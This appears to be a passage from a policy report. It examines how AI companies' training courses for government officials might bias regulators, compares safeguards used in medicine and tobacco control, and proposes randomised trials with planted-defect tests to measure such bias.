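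Company employees generally can't plan or teach an accredited medical course. One of the few exceptions lets them show doctors how to use a device safely, as long as they don't recommend whether or when to use it. An AI agency could copy this distinction. A company engineer could teach investigators how to read the company's system logs, while someone independent of the company taught them how to judge whether the safeguards were good enough.

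The evidence that separation works is fairly weak. *The Effect of Industry Support on Participants' Perceptions of Bias in Continuing Medical Education* (Kawczak et al., 2010) examined feedback on 346 courses at the Cleveland Clinic. Few participants reported commercial bias, whether or not a company had helped pay for the course. This is mildly reassuring, but people are poor judges of influence on themselves, and the study didn't measure what the doctors prescribed. Separation also leaves companies free to choose which subjects to fund, as the sponsors of the Manne programme for judges did.

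No accreditation body requires AI companies to keep their staff out of courses for officials, and OpenAI designs and teaches many of these courses itself. Setting up an independent organiser would cost money, and officials would lose some contact with the people who know the models best. The organiser could keep some of that contact by inviting them to answer questions after the main teaching.

### Limiting access

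Hospitals have gone further and restricted drug companies' access to doctors. *Association Between Academic Medical Center Pharmaceutical Detailing Policies and Physician Prescribing* (Larkin, Ang and colleagues, 2017) examined restrictions on sales visits introduced by 19 teaching hospitals in five US states between 2006 and 2012. It used more than 16 million prescriptions to compare 2,126 doctors at these hospitals with 24,593 similar doctors elsewhere.

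Before the restrictions, a drug that companies promoted through sales visits had an average of 19.3% of the prescriptions in its class. The restrictions were associated with a fall in that share of 1.67 percentage points, or about 9%. Drugs without sales visits gained 0.84 points on average.

Stricter policies seem to have had more effect. Eleven hospitals limited gifts, restricted sales representatives' movements and had ways to enforce the rules, and prescribing changed clearly at eight of them. It changed clearly at only one of the other eight hospitals. A rule that an agency announces but never enforces may therefore have very little effect.

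The hospitals chose their own policies, so this wasn't a randomised trial. Some may have encouraged doctors to prescribe cheaper drugs at the same time as they restricted visits. But the comparison with thousands of other doctors makes a national trend an unlikely explanation, and the result fits the evidence that doctors prescribe more of a drug when they have more contact with its maker.

Restrictions can also cut off useful information. *Can Access Limits on Sales Representatives to Physicians Affect Clinical Prescription Decisions?* (Chressanthis et al., 2012) found that doctors who were hard for representatives to reach took longer to adopt a new diabetes drug, and longer to cut back on another after the FDA warned about its heart risks. Some of the researchers had ties to the industry, and doctors who refuse visits may differ from others in ways the study couldn't measure. The second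 finding is still a concern for AI agencies, because an official who avoids a company might be slower to hear about a flaw.

The US and Britain seem to have no general limit on how often AI companies can teach officials. An agency could adopt one, for example by allowing group briefings but not private coaching. It would then need another way to learn about new models quickly.

### Near-exclusion of tobacco companies

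The World Health Organization's tobacco control treaty, which has more than 180 parties, takes the strictest approach. Article 5.3 requires governments to protect their tobacco control policies "from commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry". In 2008, the parties adopted guidelines that advise governments to meet the industry only when regulation requires it, and to make those meetings as open as possible. The guidelines also advise governments to refuse the industry's gifts, partnerships and help with drafting policy.

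The guidelines start from the principle that the tobacco industry's interests and public health are in "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict". If a government followed them fully, a tobacco company couldn't run a course for health officials on the dangers of smoking. Inspectors could still visit a factory or demand sales records, because they need those contacts to regulate the company.

*Controlling Corporate Influence in Health Policy Making?* (Fooks et al., 2017) found that many countries had put few of the recommended measures into practice. Tobacco companies have also continued to train customs officers in some countries, for example to recognise counterfeit cigarettes. Customs officers need this skill, but the training gives the companies a friendly relationship with people who enforce tobacco taxes.

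It is hard to tell how much Article 5.3 has reduced smoking or changed policy. Countries that took it seriously often also raised taxes and banned advertising, and governments that were already determined to resist the industry were probably more likely to follow the guidelines. The evidence that tobacco companies tried to weaken regulation is stronger than the evidence that this rule stopped them.

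Article 5.3 doesn't cover AI, and copying it in full would be a mistake. AI officials may need a developer to explain how its latest model behaves, whereas health officials don't need a cigarette maker to explain what smoking does. Governments also want many uses of AI to succeed. A narrower version could still work for officials who investigate a particular company. They would meet its staff only when the investigation required it, keep a record of each meeting, and get their general training elsewhere. These rules would make conversations slower and more formal, and some engineers might not speak without a lawyer present.

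### When disclosure backfires

Disclosing a course's funder to officials is cheaper than any of these restrictions. But disclosure can make biased advice worse, as Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) showed in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*.

In one experiment, students estimated the value of jars of coins that they could see only briefly and from a distance. Other students, who had a better look, advised them. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, while others earned more when it was high. In one version, the estimators learned that their adviser earned more for a high estimate.

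| How the adviser earned money | Average advice | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| From accurate estimates | About $16 | About $14 |
| From high estimates, not disclosed | About $20 | About $17 |
| From high estimates, disclosed | About $24 | About $18 |

Disclosure made people more suspicious, so they subtracted about $6 from the advice, compared with $3 when they didn't know about the conflict. But advisers who knew the conflict had been disclosed raised their advice by $4, which more than offset the extra $3 that people subtracted. Disclosure therefore left the estimates slightly higher, and the people making them earned less.

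The advisers may have exaggerated because they expected people to discount their advice. They may also have felt freer to exaggerate once they had given fair warning. A company teacher who begins by disclosing a stake in the subject could do the same, though a professional with a reputation to protect might be more careful than a student in a one-off experiment.

*The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) later reported that people who learned of an adviser's conflict of interest trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it, because refusing would have implied that they thought the adviser was dishonest. The pressure was weaker when someone else disclosed the conflict, or when people could decide in private. The agency itself could therefore tell staff about the company's conflict, and ask for their opinions after the company's teachers have left.

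Disclosure can work better when advisers can avoid the conflict of interest. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers choose whether to have a conflict, and those who would have to disclose it were more likely to turn it down. This effect could help when an independent academic is deciding whether to take a company's money, but not with the company's own employees, who have a conflict whatever they disclose.

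Evidence from medicine is mixed too. In a randomised trial at the Cleveland Clinic, Rose and colleagues (2019) sent some patients a letter about payments their doctors had received from industry. *Patient Responses to Physician Disclosures of Industry Conflicts of Interest* reports that the letters made patients better informed but did not make them less trusting or less likely to keep their appointments. Guo, Sriram and Manchanda (2020) found in *Let the Sunshine In* that doctors in Massachusetts prescribed fewer branded drugs after the state made companies publish their payments to doctors. Publication may have changed how the doctors behaved, even if few patients looked up the figures.

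For AI courses, a public record is probably more useful than a warning on the first slide. Officials at an OpenAI course already know that OpenAI has an interest in how it is regulated, but they are less likely to know how many safety tests the company ran, which results it left out, or which of their colleagues had private coaching.

### Rules for a company's course

An agency that wants to keep company teachers could adopt several other rules. Most are untested on AI courses, so the case for them rests on experience elsewhere and on how they would probably work.

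If a company published its course's slides, exercises and recordings, outsiders could check them for mistakes and for harms the course leaves out. OpenAI already publishes many of its materials. Publishing an introductory course has few drawbacks. Publishing an advanced one might help attackers or reveal trade secrets, and a company that had to publish everything might teach only what it had already made public. The officials' agency could instead publish the agenda and a list of the subjects it was keeping confidential, and let an independent expert see the rest.

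**Using several competing providers** can help because a company has little reason to explain its own product's weaknesses, but its rivals do. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) showed that competition between biased sources can lead even an unsophisticated decision-maker to the truth if the sources' interests are sufficiently opposed. OpenAI and Anthropic might each point out flaws in the other's safeguards, but they might both oppose a rule that made developers liable for misuse. Attending three companies' courses would also take officials three times as long as attending one, and perhaps only large companies could afford to teach them.

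Including a critic among the teachers lets officials hear objections that apply to all the competing companies, such as that a product may not belong on sale at all. The critic needs a proper share of the time, because ten minutes at the end of a two-day workshop won't balance the companies' teaching. The agency would have to pay, since many critics work for universities or small charities. Critics also have their own opinions and funders, and some company engineers would refuse to discuss their failures in front of them. A separate session for the critic would avoid that problem, but officials wouldn't hear each side answer the other.

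**Pooled funding.** Companies could pay into a common fund, and an independent body could decide what to teach. US opioid makers have done something similar for doctors under an FDA safety programme that began in 2012. They jointly paid for accredited courses that followed an outline written by the agency, and no single company could pay for a course about its own drug. But the courses reached fewer prescribers than planned. Heyward and colleagues (2020) reviewed the FDA's records for *JAMA Internal Medicine* and found no clear evidence that the programme had made prescribing safer.

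A pooled fund stops one company from favouring its own product, but it doesn't remove an interest all the companies share. It also gives them little reason to contribute, because they can't choose the subject, meet possible customers or put their names on the course. A voluntary fund might therefore soon run out of money. A compulsory levy would avoid this, but usually needs legislation.

One safeguard would be to bar officials who have taken a company's course from decisions about that company for a period, perhaps a year. Federal ethics rules already restrict some dealings with a former employer for a year. The bar would give gratitude and personal ties time to fade, and it would reassure the public even if the course had done no harm.

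Barring officials from cases involving a company that trained them is the hardest rule for a small team to apply. If four of an agency's twelve investigators took a company's course, only the eight who knew less about its products could work on its case. The rule makes more sense for private coaching, long workshops and anything that includes hospitality, but it would be absurd to apply it to everyone who had watched a public webinar. The agency could also send someone from outside the investigation to the course and have them write down what they learned for the investigators to check.

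With all these rules, the agency would lose some willing teachers. Companies that mainly want customers would lose interest first, which might not matter to an agency that only needed lessons in oversight. The loss would matter more if the rules kept out a safety engineer who wanted to explain a serious flaw but whose employer's lawyers objected to publication. An agency should therefore apply the strictest rules only to the officials with the most power over the company, and provide a private way to report safety problems.

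### The OpenAI agreement

OpenAI's September 2026 deal with the US government is a good test of these safeguards because it combines cheap software with training. GSA announced that the deal "includes training and enablement resources". Because agencies buy these through GSA's main contracting system, the training appears to fall outside the definition of a gift for executive branch staff.

| Safeguard | What the public announcements provide |
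|---|---|
| Independent control of the content | None; OpenAI runs its own Government Academy |
| Limits on access to officials | None |
| Disclosure | Officials know who is teaching, but there is no promise to publish who attends |
| Published materials | No requirement, though OpenAI puts many online |
| Competing providers | Agencies can buy from rivals, but don't have to hear from them |
| Critics among the teachers | None |
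| Pooled funding | None |
| Bar on handling OpenAI's case | None |

The deal's protections cover an agency's data and budget, but not its staff's judgement. It uses GSA's standard AI terms to protect government data, and OpenAI promises to provide spending controls and not to train its models on what ChatGPT Enterprise customers enter. OpenAI also promises "buyer guidance", so the seller will advise agencies on how to buy. Four days after the announcement, OpenAI (2026) held a webinar to introduce the deal to government leaders, which covered prices and the available training.

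Most of the people who can use the deal probably don't need these safeguards. Benefits staff learning to summarise letters don't need a critic at their training or a year's recusal from matters involving OpenAI. Applying every safeguard to every eligible worker would be expensive and protect almost nobody.

The few officials who could make decisions about OpenAI need more safeguards. GSA could ask for three changes without altering the price: a public list of courses and the agencies that took them, an independent session on the product's known failures, and no private coaching for officials who are working on a case or safety test involving OpenAI. Courts and Congress, which can also buy under the deal, would have to adopt their own versions. If OpenAI refused to fund the independent session, the government could pay for it with a small part of what it saves on licences.

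## How could an agency test whether a course has biased its staff?

An agency won't know whether it needs these safeguards, or whether they work, until it tests how a company's course affects its staff. The most reliable test is an experiment that compares trainees with similar officials who learned from someone else or took no course. Evaluations of AI courses for officials mostly measure whether people liked the course or feel more confident, and a biased course could score well on both.

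### What existing evaluations measure

GSA's *Empowering responsible AI* (2024) reports that more than 14,000 people registered for a series of federal AI courses taught by universities including Stanford and Princeton. The only result it gives is an average satisfaction rating of 92%. Apolitical's *The Government AI Campus in Action* (2025) describes free online courses for officials, partly funded by Google's charity, Google.org. More than 62,000 people had enrolled, and learners rated their likelihood of recommending a course at 8.6 out of 10.

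Other evaluations measure confidence. InnovateUS, a non-profit that has trained more than 250,000 American public employees, collected 106,300 survey responses before its courses and 67,002 afterwards. Blake's *51% of Public Workers New to AI, InnovateUS Reports* (2026) notes that the surveys cover people's confidence and how they intend to use AI, not what they later did at work. Reboot Democracy's *From Curiosity to Capability* says that whether training changes everyday work is still "the bigger question". The drop in responses will also make the benefit look too large if people who got little from a course were less likely to reply. According to The Living Library, InnovateUS also gives learners matched tests before and after training, which should help with this.

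Course providers often evaluate themselves. The research team at InnovateUS, a non-profit, runs its feedback survey. Google announced that Google.org would give InnovateUS $5 million. In Brazil, the creator of a 20-hour AI course for officials also wrote *The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (2026), which reports productivity gains in two cases.

Even an independent survey or quiz couldn't tell learning from bias. Suppose one group of investigators takes a balanced course on AI safety tests, and another sees only the clean results, as in the earlier example of ten tests. Both groups could enjoy their course, feel more confident and get nine out of ten in a quiz on the material. The quiz can't reveal the second group's misplaced trust because it doesn't cover what the teacher left out.

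Randomised trials can show more. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) tested JudgeGPT, a legal chatbot they had built on OpenAI's models, with 1,559 Pakistani trial judges. They randomly gave 1,197 judges the chatbot and a course on how to use it, 180 the chatbot and a general course on technology and law, and 182 only the general course. About three months later, judges with the chatbot were about 0.38 standard deviations more supportive of using AI in their work. Courts with more judges who had taken the chatbot course also closed more cases, without a higher rate of appeals, so the judges had some reason to be more supportive. But the trial didn't measure whether the judges became more lenient towards AI companies, and no AI company taught the course.

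*Training Policymakers in AI* (Chen, Mehmood and Naseer, 2021) describes a planned trial that comes closer to testing for bias. It would randomly assign 300 senior Pakistani officials to a workshop on AI's benefits, a workshop on its harms, or no workshop. The same researchers later reported, in *AI Education as State Capacity* (2024), that AI workshops affected officials' willingness to adopt AI and their funding for digitisation, and that "AI fairness activism" reduced both. A course's emphasis can therefore change how officials spend public money. But the 2021 trial was designed mainly to measure officials' opinions of AI and their policy decisions, neither of which would show which group understood AI better.

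### Choosing who takes the course

Officials who choose a company's course may differ from those who don't, as with the Manne judges. If the course has more applicants than places, the agency can avoid this problem by drawing lots and letting those who lose take the course later. The JudgeGPT researchers did this at first. According to their analysis plan, also called *Courts of Tomorrow* (2024), 979 judges signed up in February 2024. The researchers gave 487 of them the chatbot and course and scheduled the other 492 for September.

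A lottery can work for a compulsory course too. The United Arab Emirates requires more than 54,000 federal staff to take one of Apolitical's courses, for example. A government in that position could draw lots to decide who takes the course first.

The trial needs three groups. One takes the company's course, another takes an independent course of the same length, and the third takes no course. Without the independent course, the agency couldn't tell the company's influence from the effect of spending two days thinking about AI. Even with it, any difference between the two trained groups could come from who taught them or what they were taught. To separate these, the agency could add a fourth group in which an independent teacher uses the company's syllabus.

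### Three measures

**Ranking threats.** Before and after the course, officials rank a list of threats by how much attention the agency should give them. The agency compares each ranking with one from a mixed panel of experts and counts the pairs of threats whose order differs between the two rankings.

Suppose the panel ranks cyberattacks first, then discrimination, biological weapons and surveillance, while an official ranks cyberattacks first, then biological weapons, surveillance and discrimination. The official disagrees with the panel on two of the six possible pairs, ranking discrimination below both biological weapons and surveillance. The agency should also compare the official's ranking with the sponsor's list of threats, because an official can move away from the panel without moving towards the sponsor.

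**Finding planted defects.** Officials review a mock safety file with, say, 20 defects, half of them of kinds the company's course covered. The course might have covered tests with too few questions to support their conclusions, for example, but not hiring tools that nobody had checked for discrimination. The results would show whether a course narrows officials' attention, as the earlier coverage example assumed. The file should also include some sound passages that look suspicious, so that an official who flags everything doesn't get full marks. Neither course provider should see the file in advance.

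In one test, officials question actors who play representatives of the course's sponsor and a rival company about similar safety problems. The agency randomly assigns the problems to the companies, in case one problem is easier to pursue. Raters then read the transcripts with the company names removed and without knowing which course each official took. They score whether the official asked for the underlying records, challenged evasive answers and set a deadline. An official who scores 5 out of 10 with the sponsor and 7 with the rival has a gap of −2.

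At least two raters should score each transcript, because people disagree on such judgments. Two experienced lawyers who compared pairs of judges' opinions for the JudgeGPT trial agreed on which opinion was better 73% of the time.

### How to read the results

The table shows how the company's trainees might differ from officials who took no course.

| Measure | Learning | Bias | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
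| Threat ranking | Closer to the panel's | Further from the panel's and closer to the sponsor's | Closer to the panel's overall, but harms the course left out fall |
| Defects the course covered | Trainees find more | Trainees find no more | Trainees find more |
| Defects it left out | Trainees find at least as many | Trainees find fewer | Trainees find fewer |
| Questioning | Equally tough on both companies | Softer on the sponsor | Better questions for both, but softer on the sponsor |

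If members of the independent group also miss more of the defects that their own course left out, any short course may narrow attention, whoever teaches it. The company's influence is a better explanation for the results if only its trainees have this problem.

Measuring only the gap between sponsor and rival could miss a bias towards the whole industry. A trainee who became more sympathetic to all AI companies might go equally easy on both, so the agency should also compare each group's average toughness. Knowledge can also hide favouritism, because someone who has studied the sponsor's product can ask more precise questions about it and might score highly while still accepting weak answers. Raters should therefore score how well-informed the questions are separately from how hard the official presses.

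### How many officials would the trial need?

A standard deviation measures how much people's scores vary around the average. If officials find an average of 10 of the 20 defects, with a standard deviation of 4, then a difference of 0.3 standard deviations is 1.2 defects. Researchers often aim for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. With two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is about

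2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*² = 15.7 ÷ *d*²,

where *d* is the difference in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. For a difference of 0.3, this gives 15.7 ÷ 0.09, or about 175 people in each group and 525 in a three-group trial.

OpenAI's Canberra workshop had 60 participants. A trial that split a class of that size into two groups of 30 could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.72 standard deviations or more, which is nearly three defects. If the true difference were 0.3 standard deviations, the trial would miss it about four times in five.

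A trial this small would probably miss some effects of training, such as the change in the Pakistani judges' support for AI. Mehmood, Naseer and Chen found in *Altruism in governance* that training Pakistan's junior ministers in empathy raised their altruism by at least 0.4 standard deviations, and a trial with a class of 60 could also miss an effect of that size. If an agency tested one class and found no bias, that would therefore be very weak evidence that the course had not biased its staff.

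The US testing centre has only a few dozen staff, so it couldn't run the full trial alone. Several agencies could combine their classes, with a separate lottery in each class. Nine classes of 60 would provide enough people. But if the agencies included staff who handle benefits to reach that total, the trial would mostly measure how the course affects people with no power over the company.

Testing everyone before the course also reduces the number of officials needed. If their scores before and after have a correlation of 0.7, the agency needs only 51% as many people (1 − 0.7² = 0.51), or about 90 in each group. It would have to write two mock files of equal difficulty, so that officials couldn't reuse answers they remembered from the first test.

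The agency should choose its main comparison before it sees any results. Comparing the company's trainees with two other groups on three measures gives six chances of a false alarm. If the course had no effect and the six tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 26%.

### What could make the results misleading

The expert panel may share the industry's view of which harms matter. If most of its members have worked for AI companies or taken their money, trainees who adopt the industry's priorities will seem to have become more accurate. The panel should include people such as discrimination lawyers and consumer advocates, who study other harms, and the agency should publish each member's ranking and funding. It could then compare the trainees' rankings with those of members who have industry ties, and separately with those of members who don't. If trainees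 move towards one group and away from the other, the agency will know which group's view they have adopted, but not whether that view is right. The test with planted defects depends less on opinion, although someone still has to choose the defects.

Some effects may take years to appear, for instance if an official stays in touch with the company's engineers and starts to hope for a job there. The agency could repeat the tests after one year and after three, but some people will have left by then. If it expects to lose 30% of each group, it should start with 250 people to finish with 175. It should also try to follow anyone who leaves to work for the sponsor, since they may be the most affected. The comparison group would also disappear once everyone on the waiting list had taken the course, as in the Manne study. The agency could avoid this by giving people who lost the lottery the independent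 course instead.

Officials who know the agency is looking for favouritism will probably be tougher on the sponsor than usual, which could make a biased course look harmless. With an ethics committee's approval, the agency could tell them only that it is studying how officials review safety files, and explain the rest afterwards. The sponsor may also change its behaviour, for example by sending its most balanced teachers. The agency could record some of the sponsor's ordinary classes to check whether the one it tested was typical.

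### What documents and secondment records could add

Memos, draft rules and requests for information show what officials do when they aren't taking a test. Software could compare the wording of documents written before and after training with both courses' materials, much as researchers did with the opinions of judges who took the Manne course. Common terms such as "jailbreak" would prove little. It would be better evidence if an official started using an unusual phrase from the company's slides, or stopped mentioning a harm they used to raise often.

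People would need to check a sample of the software's results. In the JudgeGPT trial, an AI model agreed with the lawyers on which opinion was better 71% of the time, almost as often as the lawyers agreed with each other. The agency would also need to know which officials use AI to write, because someone who drafts memos with ChatGPT may pick up phrases from it that they never heard on OpenAI's course.

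Secondments are harder to study because managers choose where secondees go. If an agency kept the register suggested earlier and added dates and drafts, it could compare teams that hosted AI company staff with teams that hosted academics, before and after the secondees arrived. But a team that asks for an AI company's engineer may already be changing its priorities, so a difference wouldn't prove that the engineer caused it. If the agency had as few AI placements as Britain's scheme advertises, the records would be most useful for choosing which drafts to review.
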